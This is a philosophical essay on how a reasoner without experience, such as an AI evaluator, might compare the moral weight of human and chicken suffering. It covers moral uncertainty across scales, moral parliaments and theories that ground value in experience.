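St. Jules thinks a reasoner without experience could still base an ethics on a third-person concept of suffering. In another discussion, he added that an AI might be in this position. But he doubts that such a reasoner could find a good way to put everything on a common scale. It could choose a scale, but only by fixing something fairly arbitrary. He thinks it should instead divide its credence among several scales and use a method for moral uncertainty that doesn't require comparing them.

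If the evaluator measures in human units, with Ana's pain on Tuesday as one unit by definition, the calculation leaves out uncertainty about how large that pain was. Ackermans examines a version of the envelope argument with the same problem. The reasoner takes the actual amount in the chosen envelope as the unit, whatever it is, and considers only whether the other envelope holds half or twice that amount. The averages are correct, but they leave out uncertainty about the size of the unit, which is relevant to whether to swap. The evaluator could equally well define the unit as whatever a certain chicken felt on Tuesday, and reach the opposite decision.

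Shiller suggests a way of comparing moral theories that someone without feelings could also use. Suppose one theory values only pleasure and the absence of pain, and another values those things for the same reasons but also values autonomy. It seems reasonable to assume that pain is equally bad on both theories, and we can then measure autonomy against it. This works well when the theories overlap in one place. But the two hypotheses about chickens overlap in two places, since both treat human pain and chicken pain as bad because of how they feel, and the method lets us hold the badness of either one constant.

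St. Jules's answer still seems too pessimistic about some cases. Suppose the 1/100 hypothesis is that chickens lack a pathway that makes pain stronger in people. This gives the evaluator no reason to change its view of how strong human pain is. Even Howard would treat human welfare as equal across the hypotheses in cases like this, and the evaluator could do the same. If the hypothesis is instead that feelings get stronger with more neurons, it could mean that chickens feel less than we thought or that humans feel more, as with Howard's two neuron theories. The evaluator has no experience of pain to help it decide which.

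Knowing more about chickens might not help much. In another essay, St. Jules considers someone who knows exactly what goes on in a chicken's brain but not which of those processes suffering requires. Suppose this person is 80% confident in a standard that chickens and humans meet equally well, and 20% confident in a more demanding standard that only humans meet. This would seem to give a chicken 80% of a human's weight.

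| Value of meeting the demanding standard, relative to the other | Chicken's expected weight | Human's expected weight | Chicken as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.80002 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 200,000.8 | 0.0004% |

The probabilities are the same in every row. A little doubt about the facts makes the last row less extreme. If there is a 1% chance that chickens meet the demanding standard, their share in that row rises to about 1%. The evaluator can't resolve the differences between rows by averaging over them, because it would first have to decide how much a unit in one row is worth in another.

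### Deciding between scales

Suppose the evaluator gives half its credence to a scale that fixes the human value and half to a scale that fixes the chicken value. It has to divide a fund, and each $1,000 helps either one human or ten chickens. We know from the first example how much each use of the money is worth on each scale.

| | $1,000 for one human | $1,000 for ten chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Human scale | 1 | 5.05 |
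| Chicken scale | 50.5 | 10 |

In a moral parliament, each scale has a party whose number of seats depends on the evaluator's credence in that scale. The parties vote, make deals, and may divide the money. Tomasik prefers this approach. It doesn't require comparing one party's numbers with another's, so multiplying all the figures in the second row by a thousand makes no difference.

Variance voting gives the scales equal variance, as we did earlier for Ana and Ben, and then averages them. With only these two options, each scale has the same influence per unit of credence. Helping the human and helping the ten chickens therefore tie if the evaluator gives the two scales equal credence. With 60% credence in the chicken scale, the evaluator would help the human.

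Someone who prefers bargaining could use John Nash's rule, which chooses the division with the largest product of the parties' gains. If the fund does nothing unless the parties agree, they divide it equally between humans and chickens. On average, each $1,000 is then worth 3.025 on the human scale and 30.25 on the chicken scale, with a product of about 91.5. Giving everything to either humans or chickens has a product of 50.5. Changing the unit of either scale multiplies all of these products by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice.

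The result depends heavily on what happens if the parties don't agree, though. If all the money will go to humans unless both parties agree otherwise, the chicken-scale party loses by any change and refuses it, so the chickens get nothing. The evaluator no longer has to choose an exchange rate between the scales, but still has to choose a starting point for the negotiations.

The evaluator also has to decide how many seats to give each party. A credence is normally a degree of belief that something is true, but if no scale is the true one, it isn't clear what a 50% credence in the chicken scale is a belief about. There could also be scales based on pigs, salmon and shrimp, and the evaluator would need a reason to give any of them more seats than another. These choices are also arbitrary, but they are probably less dangerous. Moving a tenth of the seats from one party to another might move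 around a tenth of the money, whereas changing the unit in the original calculation moved all of it.

Simple rules for giving each view equal influence can have odd results. Tomasik considers someone unsure whether only their own welfare matters or the welfare of every animal on Earth. The zero-one rule scales each view so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. This person can raise their own welfare by a tenth of that scale much more easily than they can raise the welfare of all animals by a tenth, so the rule will probably favour acting selfishly.

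Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets" for different worldviews, each with its own standard for judging grants. Karnofsky illustrated one advantage with invented figures. Suppose campaigns against cages improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, while the best ordinary charities for people improve one year of human life for $500. If a chicken counts for 0.5% of a human on average across worldviews, the campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar. Suppose also that a treatment for a rare disease would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. At 2 human years per dollar, it would be 1,000 times better than the ordinary charities but still worse than the campaigns, which achieve the equivalent of 5. A donor who used the average weight for every grant would turn the treatment down, while one with separate buckets could fund it from the human bucket.

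He also saw a problem with assigning a probability to the view that only humans count. Some people hold that view because they distrust explicit calculations based on guesswork about animals. If we enter their view into such a calculation, we have already assumed they are wrong.

Emily Oehlsen, who led the organisation's grants for global health and wellbeing, later wrote that it hadn't focused on directly comparing that work with its work on farm animals. It tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within each area, and used something closer to buckets to set the totals. Karnofsky expected that choosing the size of the buckets would require many deep judgement calls.

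### The human and the alien

People who fix the human value don't need these methods for chickens, but their approach has an awkward consequence when the other species can reason too, because each species can conclude that the other's pain matters more. Suppose humans and aliens agree on all the facts they can share, and think an alien's stubbed toe is equally likely to be half or twice as bad as a human's. Humans fix the value of their own stubbed toe and conclude that an alien's is, on average, 1.25 times as bad. The aliens fix the value of theirs and reach the same conclusion about humans.

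A commenter on St. Jules's essay turned this into an objection. Behind a veil of ignorance, you don't know whether you are human or alien, but you remember stubbing your toe and use that as your unit. If you are human, a human's stubbed toe counts 1 and an alien's averages 1.25. If you are an alien, the values are reversed. At even odds, both species average 1.125, so you have no reason to favour either. Once you learn which species you belong to, whichever it is, you will give something up to help the other species instead of your own.

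Giving members of the other species 1.25 times the weight of one's own would make both species worse off. Suppose rescuers always succeed in saving their own kind but save members of the other species only 85% of the time. A human rescuer compares 1 for saving a human with 0.85 × 1.25, or about 1.06, for trying to save an alien, and chooses the alien. Alien rescuers choose humans for the same reason. With equal numbers of rescuers on each side, both species lose 15% of the people they could have saved.

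The objection relies on the plausible principle that if you know in advance which way some evidence will change your mind, you should change it now. Several replies are possible.

**A prior over amounts.** The standard solution to the original puzzle is that the other envelope can't be equally likely to hold half or twice as much for every amount you might find in yours. For example, suppose there are ten possible pairs, from $1 and $2 up to $512 and $1,024, all equally likely. If you find less than $1,024 in your envelope, you should swap. If you find $1,024, you would lose $512 by swapping, and this loss exactly cancels the gains from the other cases when you average over all of them.

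Shiller thinks the same reasoning makes the alien case easier to accept. Suppose human and alien experiences could each be worth either *N* or *N*/2, and one is worth twice the other. Someone who discovers that human experience is worth *N* should conclude that alien experience is worth *N*/2, and so shouldn't favour the alien. If they would favour the alien whatever they discovered, their starting beliefs must have been unusual. They may have thought aliens could reach higher values than humans, in which case they should have favoured aliens before learning what human experience is worth. Or they may have given every particular value a probability of zero, which causes trouble for expected-value reasoning anyway.

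This reply would require people to ask how intense they would have expected experience to be before having any, and then compare that with what they actually feel. Anyone who finds it more intense than expected would have evidence that humans matter more relative to animals. The commenter on Shiller's post who pointed this out had never seen anyone attempt the comparison, and suspected that it makes no sense. It is particularly hard for the evaluator to make sense of, because the evaluator has no unit in which to state its expectations. Like Howard's robot, it wouldn't be surprised by any amount of intensity.

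**Moral trade.** St. Jules accepts that humans and aliens will disagree, because each has access to facts about its own suffering that it can't yet convey to the other. They could agree that each side will rescue its own, much as someone who has an orange but prefers apples can trade with someone in the opposite position. The critic replied that this is a poor comparison, because people who like different fruit want different things, while the humans and aliens both want to prevent as much suffering as possible. They may also be unable to make a deal, for instance if they never meet, and chickens can't make one at all.

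**Keeping both stances.** A human could keep giving weight to the alien's point of view after learning that they are human. Because the two points of view have no common scale, the human would need something like a parliament, and would be in much the same position as the evaluator. St. Jules finds this defensible for aliens. It is harder to apply to chickens, which presumably have no view about the moral weight of humans. We would have to imagine what an intelligent, impartial chicken would think, which he finds speculative and weird. He also worries that deferring this much to other points of view may lead someone to abandon their own moral beliefs, perhaps including the belief that everyone's welfare matters.

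**Advance commitment.** The critic gave another example in which two people each study a different charitable programme, one bed nets and the other pills against parasitic worms. Both think that one programme is twice as good as the other, with even odds as to which. Studying a programme makes each person 10% more effective at carrying it out. But each then uses the familiar programme as the unit, values the other at 1.25, and gives up the 10% advantage to switch. If they had promised at the start not to switch, they would have done 10% more good between them.

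St. Jules isn't sure he would want to bind himself with this promise, because he would expect to regret it whichever programme he studied. He is more sympathetic to giving some weight to evidence you could have gathered but didn't, since you know it would have supported the opposite conclusion. The critic would go further and act as if he had made the promise, even if he only thought of it afterwards.

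St. Jules also argued that humans are never in the position the objection describes. They have always understood suffering through their own, so they have no earlier, neutral opinion to depart from. That may answer the objection for humans, but the evaluator does begin behind the veil. As long as it feels nothing, it has no reason to favour either species and won't pay to switch.

The difficulty comes if someone offers to let the evaluator feel pain. St. Jules thinks that a reasoner who began without experience and then suffered as a human could rule out many scales and would end up measuring in human units. In our first example, the evaluator can work out beforehand what it would decide. If it feels human pain, it will help the ten chickens, and if it feels chicken pain, it will help the human. Someone who wanted more money for chickens could therefore get it by making the evaluator feel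 human pain. This seems more like changing what the evaluator cares about than teaching it how much chickens matter, and St. Jules himself says that switching after the veil lifts could look more like a change of preference.

### Small chances of enormous welfare

Fixing the human value can also let unlikely possibilities dominate. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a certain kind of artificial mind can feel a million times as much as a human. Its expected weight is then at least 100 humans, even if it probably feels nothing. In human units, another being's weight can't fall below zero if we assume that its welfare can't count against it, but it has no upper limit. The commenter who raised the veil objection thought this was the central problem with fixing the human value, and mentioned insects and single-celled organisms as well as artificial minds.

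St. Jules agrees that the problem is serious but blames the practice of maximising expected value, which he doubts for other reasons. He would give more influence to views that limit risky bets, but these views have to be applied consistently. Someone who refuses to help chickens because there is only a 1% chance that chickens matter should also refuse to stake everything on a project for humans that has a 1% chance of working.

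Changing the unit only changes which unlikely possibilities dominate. Measured in chicken units, a human's moral weight can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. Tomasik notes that someone might give some probability to moral weight growing with the square of the number of neurons, exponentially, or faster still. On the most extreme versions, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would matter more than all other humans combined. If we fix the value of a small brain, even a tiny chance that such a theory is true will outweigh everything else.

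A parliament limits fanaticism. The human-scale party may want to spend its whole share on artificial minds, but it can't take the chicken-scale party's share, however large its estimates of their welfare become. If artificial minds can in fact feel a million times as much as humans, that limit would be an enormous mistake by the human scale, and the evaluator would have no common scale for comparing that mistake with the fanaticism the limit prevented.

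## What it means to ground value in experience

All of these methods for setting moral weights assume that suffering is bad. People seem to know this from having suffered, whereas the unfeeling evaluator has only their word for it. Many philosophers hold that value is grounded in experience, but "grounded" can mean at least three things here, and not all of them imply that a reasoner with no experience has no access to value.

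### Three claims about feeling and value

The value claim is that how an experience feels makes it good or bad for whoever has it. The knowledge claim is that nobody can know that pain is bad, or how bad, without having felt it or something like it. The meaning claim is that "suffering" gets its meaning from felt examples, so someone without such examples doesn't mean the same thing by the word as the rest of us.

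If the knowledge claim or the meaning claim is true, it counts directly against the evaluator. The value claim is about burns and the people who have them, and it could be true even if nobody ever thought about the subject. To draw a conclusion about the evaluator from it, we need a further premise, perhaps that nobody can know that a thing has some property without first-hand knowledge of what gives it that property. This is false as a general principle, since doctors knew that aspirin relieves headaches about seventy years before anyone found out how.

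In *Metaethical Experientialism*, the philosopher Lee accepts the value claim for at least some experiences. He also argues that anyone who knows how extreme pain feels is in a position to know that it is bad. For readers who doubt this, he suggests heating a skillet for three minutes, pressing a hand against it, and asking whether anyone having exactly that experience would be having a bad one.

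On this view, knowing how pain feels is enough for knowing that it is bad. It does not follow that someone who has never been burnt cannot know that the pain of a burn is bad. Standing in the rain is enough for knowing that it is raining, but someone indoors can also learn this from a phone call. The knowledge claim is that experience is the only way to know that pain is bad, and that needs a separate argument.

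Lee thinks that people who know what an experience is like, such as drinking coffee or petting a friendly wombat, also know at least roughly how good or bad it is. He limits this claim to the value of experiences. On other ethical questions, he is inclined to think that things matter because we value them, so an evaluator without first-person experience would have no special disadvantage there.

Other philosophers tie value to experience more tightly. In *The feeling of value*, Rawlette (2016) holds that value is a quality of conscious experience that we experience directly. She also thinks these experiences give us the basic content of our concepts of good and bad. This extends the claim about meaning from "suffering" to "bad". If she is right, the evaluator could repeat true sentences about what matters without fully understanding them. In *Essays in the philosophy of motivation, normativity,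 and self-knowledge*, Kinakin (2024) suggests that people can learn some moral facts by introspection, such as the badness of an unpleasant pain. The evaluator has no pains to introspect, so it would have to learn these facts another way, if it could learn them at all.

### What a first pain teaches

Jackson's Mary learns something when she first sees colour. In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2009) asks what someone would learn from a first pain, and argues that this would include new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or of what we have reason to do. Mørch summarises the argument in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* as saying that the person learns what pain is like, why it is bad and why we shouldn't inflict it on others.

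Kahane's main target is internalism about reasons, the view that what people have reason to do depends on what they want, or would want if they thought clearly. Suppose Nora has never been in pain and has no particular wish to avoid it. Then she burns her hand on a stove. An internalist can say that the burn gives her a new desire, and with it a new reason to stay away from stoves. But she seems to discover something that was true before the accident, such as that she already had a reason not to push her friends against the stove. If the reason was there before the desire, the desire didn't create it. (An internalist could reply that Nora already had some other desire, perhaps to be kind, and has only learned how to act on it.)

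If Kahane is right, the evaluator is missing a fact about what matters. The evaluator may still correctly believe, on other grounds, that pain is bad.

Mørch thinks that a first pain also teaches why people in fact try to avoid pain, which is not a lesson about value. In her version of the story, Mary has studied the physiology of pain for years but cannot feel it. She finds a cure for her condition, burns her hand, and understands why everyone makes such a fuss about pain. A second character, Maya, hasn't studied pain and doesn't even know that people avoid it. Mørch argues that when Maya steps on a nail, she can predict from this single case that everyone who feels this will try to avoid it unless they have some other reason not to.

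The evaluator would need many observations to make the same prediction, but it has those observations, so its prediction would be equally good. It would explain the pattern less well. It could explain why people pull their hands away by describing their nerves, explain the nerves by chemistry and the chemistry by physics, and end at laws that nobody can explain. Someone who has been burnt can say that people avoid being burnt because it feels like this, and Mørch thinks that no further "why?" arises. On her account, the evaluator lacks an explanation of what people do, but this alone doesn't give it a wrong belief about what matters or how much.

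### Being told that pain is bad

Before the accident, Nora could have asked her friends whether pain is bad, and they would have told her that it is. If they know this and she has good reason to trust them, it seems she would then know it too. Most of us know that kidney stones are terrible from what others tell us. The evaluator can also ask people, so it could apparently learn that pain is bad without feeling any.

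Kahane's defenders could answer that Nora knew that pain is bad but didn't understand why. Philosophers commonly think that understanding is harder to get from other people's word than knowledge is. If a good mathematician tells you a theorem is true, you know that it is, but you may have no idea why. Nora seems to have been in this position before the burn, and the evaluator may always be in it.

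Someone who understands why a theorem holds can often tell whether it still holds when the assumptions change. Similarly, someone who has felt pain may be better at judging unusual cases. For example, people enjoy spicy food and deep-tissue massage partly because of how they feel, but an evaluator that knew only the sentence "pain is bad" might try to stop them. It could discover its mistake by asking them, and it would then know one more exception. It would probably make more mistakes of this kind than someone who had felt pain, but only until somebody corrected those mistakes.

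The meaning claim is more threatening because, if true, it would stop testimony from working. Lee favours the view that fully having the concept of pain requires the capacity for certain experiences. In that case, when people tell the evaluator that pain is bad, it might learn only that the sentence is true, much as you could learn from a Hungarian friend that a Hungarian sentence is true without understanding it.

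But Lee also grants that someone with a purely functional concept of pain, which picks out pain by what it does, can have thoughts about pain. He denies that they could work out from that concept alone that pain is bad. The evaluator can instead pick out a state as the one people are in when they say that something hurts, and people can then tell it that this state is bad. Lee writes that someone who knows pain only as a state of the nervous system can't know its value, "at least not via the route postulated" by his view. That qualification leaves open other routes, such as testimony.

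The evaluator's knowledge that pain is bad is still less secure than a person's. Some philosophers try to debunk this belief by arguing that evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true. Lee replies that a debunking argument works only if we can conceive of the facts being different, and that nobody who knows how a burn feels can conceive of exactly that experience not being bad. The evaluator doesn't know how a burn feels, so it presumably can conceive of this, and it can use Lee's reply only at second hand. If a sceptic persuaded most people to say that pain doesn't matter, a person could burn a finger and reconsider, but the evaluator could only count how many people held each view.

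Lee imagines another character, the hedonic invert, whose burns hurt as much as anyone's but who concludes from how the burns feel that they are good. Lee thinks this person must be reasoning badly, because their own evidence supports the opposite conclusion. An evaluator without first-person experience that came to believe pain is good would only have had the bad luck to rely on informants who were wrong.

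A friend can tell the evaluator how bad her burn is compared with her other pains, but not compared with another person's pain or a hen's. If the evaluator were burnt itself, it still wouldn't know how their pains compare.

All of this depends on somebody having felt pain. Suppose people had died out, leaving behind some hens and an evaluator that had never met anyone or read anything. It would see hens avoid a hot wire and robot vacuum cleaners avoid the stairs, and it is hard to see how it could discover that only one of these involved anything bad. So a weaker version of the knowledge claim seems right, which is that someone must have felt pain for anyone to know that it is bad, but they needn't be the same individual. An evaluator that interviews people is much better placed to judge what matters than the one among the hens, which would probably be wrong or have no opinion.

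### The sadist who understands

Philosophers who doubt that anything is objectively bad sometimes imagine an idealised version of the emperor Caligula, who understands perfectly how his victims feel and enjoys their suffering more because of it. If he is making no mistake, it is unclear in what sense suffering could be objectively bad. One reply is that this Caligula is impossible, because anyone who fully understands that another person is suffering, and takes any attitude to that suffering for its own sake, must be against it.

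The argument begins with one's own suffering. Suppose your overall state is an unpleasant −6, and you come to be in favour of it just for the way it feels. Being in favour of something involves feeling positive about it, at least in some circumstances. If you feel positive while you are suffering, the pleasant feeling adds, say, 2 points and raises your overall state to −4, so you are no longer in the state you meant to favour. Being against your suffering doesn't have this effect, because suffering already includes an aversion to itself.

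The argument then extends to other people's suffering. Suppose Job has bitten into an unpleasantly soft apple and two of his friends think about it. Both remember the texture vividly. Eliphaz thinks, in words, that Job is having an experience of that type, while Bildad uses his memory to represent Job's experience of the apple, as readers do when a biography grips them. Only Bildad uses an experience to represent the fact that Job is experiencing the texture. On this argument, fully understanding what someone else is going through requires Bildad's way of thinking.

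To fully understand a victim whose experience is at −6, then, Caligula must have a −6 experience himself and use it to represent the victim's. But his delight is in the same mind and brings the total up to −4, so he is enjoying the thought of milder suffering than he is causing. If he kept the full −6 in mind, he could only be against it. The last premise is that a state of affairs is objectively bad if everyone who fully understood it would be disposed to be against it.

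One might object that Caligula could correct for his own delight by subtracting it. The reply is that the accurate −6 would then exist only in a sealed-off part of his mind, so Caligula himself still wouldn't fully understand. This is a high standard for understanding, since it implies that nobody fully understands last year's toothache except while vividly reliving it. Defenders of the argument accept that their conclusion depends on this account of understanding.

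The evaluator can never meet that standard, but the argument doesn't imply that anyone who understands less must reach the wrong verdict. The evaluator can follow the argument, since this takes only reading and reasoning. The argument is in effect testimony about what a being with fuller understanding would think. If it is sound, the evaluator can learn from it that suffering is objectively bad. If it is unsound, it gives us no reason to think that the evaluator is missing anything.

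The evaluator couldn't share that being's attitude. If being against something requires some disposition to feel bad about it, an evaluator that spent its whole budget on relieving pain still wouldn't be against pain in this sense. It would lack concern, or at least the felt part of concern, but it wouldn't be mistaken about what matters. Ordinary people and the evaluator would both have to estimate how much suffering matters, since people are very unlikely to knowingly reproduce another person's exact degree of suffering, as defenders of the argument concede.

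### Mill's judges and Firth's observer

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better than others in quality as well as quantity. To tell which of two pleasures is better, he proposed asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, it is the better pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. He also thought that only experienced people could judge whether a pleasure was worth a certain amount of pain.

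The evaluator has experienced nothing, so it can't be one of Mill's judges. But it can learn what the judges decided, as most of Mill's readers would have to do for most pleasures. If 90 out of 100 people who know both opera and darts prefer opera, anyone can learn this by counting their votes. So on Mill's view, the evaluator can be right about what matters, and also about how much it matters, to the extent that the judges themselves can tell.

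An evaluator without first-person experience would need to decide who counts as a judge. Mill knew that some people try the higher pleasures and then settle for the lower ones, and he explained this by saying they had lost the capacity for the higher. That may be true of some of them, but it is a convenient way to dismiss people who disagree. The evaluator can't try the higher pleasures itself to see whether these people have a point, but it could look for other evidence that they have lost some capacity, such as whether they still notice differences they used to notice.

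Nobody is qualified to judge comparisons between species. People know what it is like for a human being to eat and sleep, but this may be quite different from what it is like for a pig, so Mill may have been wrong to think that a human being knows both sides of the comparison between a human life and a pig's. In a comparison between a person and a hen, everyone lacks experience of at least one side, and an evaluator without first-person experience lacks only one more.

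In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed a more demanding judge, the ideal observer. On his view, to call an act right is to say that this observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact, is impartial and consistent, has no particular passions, and is otherwise a normal person. It is also "omnipercipient", meaning that it can vividly imagine everything, including the experiences of everyone an act affects. Firth added this requirement because someone who knows all about a famine might react very differently if they also pictured it.

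The evaluator could know nearly as much as Firth's ideal observer and easily be impartial, but it can't imagine anyone's experiences. Yet if moral claims are about how the observer would react, the evaluator only has to predict that reaction. Similarly, a colour-blind printer can learn which inks people with normal sight will call red. To predict the observer's reaction, the evaluator can ask real people for their judgements, see how these change as people learn more and imagine the victims more vividly, and extrapolate.

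The evaluator could easily misjudge how much an experience matters, especially an animal's, which people may imagine vividly but inaccurately. A person who pictures a hen's broken leg is probably picturing human pain in a hen's body. On Firth's view, then, the evaluator can know what matters but is fairly likely to be wrong about how much it matters. Ordinary people would make many of the same errors, and vivid imagination might make them more confident.

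### Desires that nobody feels

So far we have assumed that the value claim is true, at least of pain. Some philosophers think that pain is bad only because we dislike it. People with pain asymbolia, a neurological disorder, say they feel pain but it doesn't hurt, and it isn't obvious that such pain is bad for them. If they have the same sensation as other people, then dislike seems to be what makes pain bad.

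Kahane (2009) rejects this inference in *Pain, dislike and experience*. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that people might not have disliked the sensation of pain, and that pain is not bad in itself when they don't. But he argues that pain could still be bad because of how it feels. Lee reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the hurt and the dislike are related. If we dislike pain because it hurts, the hurt still explains why pain is bad. If pain hurts because we dislike it, the hurt can still explain the badness. The dislike theory conflicts with Lee's view only if the hurt and the dislike are independent. In that case, someone could feel exactly what a torture victim feels, not dislike it, and be no worse off, which Lee finds very hard to believe.

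If the dislike theory is true, the evaluator needs to identify attitudes, which people reveal in what they say and do. It could then learn what matters without having felt anything. But it could still misjudge how much something matters, because it would have to compare the strength of different people's dislikes, and choices alone don't reveal how those strengths compare.

A desire theorist can go further and leave feeling out of their account of welfare. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen assumes that it is good for individuals to get what they want, and that anything that can have such goods has welfare. He argues that, given these assumptions, there are good reasons to think that some beings with no capacity for consciousness have welfare.

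Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, gives reason to question the second assumption. He distinguishes what makes someone better off from what makes something able to be better or worse off at all, and argues that consciousness is what makes the latter possible. One could then consistently hold that thermostats have desires and that welfare consists in satisfied desires, but that thermostats have no welfare because they aren't conscious. Lee compares this with weight, which depends on an object's mass but is absent when no gravity acts on the object. He argues only that this theory of desire is coherent and doesn't recommend it.

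Lee's positive case relies partly on which questions make sense. It seems reasonable to ask whether a dog's life is worth living, but odd to ask the same about a houseplant, or to ask whether you are doing better than McDonald's. We do talk about what is good for plants, but also about what is good for livers, beehives and companies. Someone who takes this talk literally for plants has to explain why it would be metaphorical when applied to the others.

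If Mogensen is right, the unfeeling evaluator might have welfare itself if it has the right kind of goals. It would then know from its own case what it is for a desire to go unmet, even though it would feel nothing. People who looked only for feelings would be wrong about what matters, because they would leave the evaluator out. The evaluator would be less tempted to make this mistake, but having desires of its own wouldn't give it a way to weigh them against anyone else's.

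### Conscious beings without pleasure or pain

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers considers beings that are conscious but have no pleasures, pains or emotions. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, hear and think, and may have projects that they value. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan for a trivial convenience, and he concludes that a being can matter morally without being able to suffer.

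Declan Smithies disagrees, holding that a being has moral status only if it is capable of affective experience, such as pleasure, pain or emotion. With Jeremy Weiss, he has also argued that desire itself requires consciousness. A defender of his view could say that when we imagine a Vulcan with an unfinished project, we also imagine that it would be disappointed if it never finished. Once we remove the disappointment, and anything else that feels good or bad, it is less clear what the Vulcan loses by not finishing.

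Lee considers a simpler being called Zero, who can experience only grey and has no desires or knowledge. He thinks it is reasonable to say that Zero has welfare, at a level of zero. Similarly, a photon has a charge of zero, whereas the number three has no charge at all. Whether a being has zero welfare or no welfare level affects averages. If Ana's welfare is 6 and Ben's is 3, their average is 4.5. Adding Zero lowers the average to 3, while adding a houseplant leaves it unchanged if houseplants have no welfare level.

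Lee also imagines a row of beings, each with only one possible experience, ordered from very pleasant to very unpleasant. All the beings on either side of Zero have welfare, so it would be strange if Zero, in the middle, were the only exception. He admits the case isn't obvious either way. A Vulcan may be better off than Zero, because on an objective-list account it could benefit from its knowledge and friendships.

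Like the evaluator, a Vulcan has no first-hand knowledge of pain. If Chalmers is right, Vulcans matter for their own sake, so a being's moral importance doesn't depend on whether it could know what suffering is like. An evaluator that measured only pleasure and pain would give Vulcans no weight, which would be wrong if Chalmers is right and correct if Smithies is. People could just as easily misjudge whether Vulcans matter, because feeling pain doesn't tell us whether a being without pain can matter. If the evaluator did give Vulcans some weight, it would still have to decide how much their projects count against somebody else's toothache, and neither a Vulcan nor a person with a toothache has first-hand knowledge of both.

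### If phenomenal consciousness is an illusion

Keith Frankish holds that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. He accepts that people have pains, in the sense of brain states that make them wince, complain and look for a painkiller. But he thinks introspection misrepresents these states as having a private, indescribable feel, which nothing has. If he is right, other people lack phenomenal consciousness just as the evaluator does, but it seems to them that they have it.

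Illusionism creates a difficulty for anyone who thought that pain is bad because of how it feels. In *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019), François Kammerer argues that illusionists have to say whether value depends on phenomenal consciousness. If it does, they may have to accept that torture isn't bad in the way we thought. Otherwise, they need to explain why value doesn't depend on it, since to most people it seems obvious that it does. According to Lee, Kammerer also thinks that the fallibility of introspection gives us reason to question whether pain is bad.

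Lee argues that the badness of pain belongs to the experience itself and not to anything it represents. Suppose you discovered that a demon had been causing all your experiences, as in Descartes. You would conclude that there had never been a tomato in front of you, but not that nothing bad had happened when you were in pain. This argument works against doubts about the outside world, but illusionists doubt whether the experience has the character it seems to have. Lee thinks illusionism is obviously false, so he doesn't need the argument to work against it.

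St. Jules replies instead that the strength of our reasons to reduce human suffering doesn't usually depend on our understanding of what suffering is. If Muehlhauser found out that the pain in his sprained ankle was a brain state that misrepresented itself, he would presumably want it to stop just as much.

Whether this answers Kammerer depends on what kind of discovery illusionism would be. When people discovered that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, they had as much reason to drink it as before. But someone who pays a priest every month to keep a ghost quiet loses the reason to pay on learning that there is no ghost. St. Jules assumes that illusionism would be like the discovery about water, and would leave our reasons to care about suffering intact. Illusionists can support him by saying that people's aversion, distress and wish for relief all survive the discovery, and that these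 were what mattered. Someone who accepts the value claim will answer that what mattered was the felt quality, which doesn't exist if illusionism is true.

If suffering is like water, the evaluator can study the same brain states as everyone else and know that they are bad. It might be worse at estimating how bad they are, because it has never been in them, but it would have no reason to be wrong about whether they matter. If suffering is like the ghost, people are wrong about what matters. The evaluator is not under the illusion, but it would probably make the same mistake, because it learned from people that suffering is bad.
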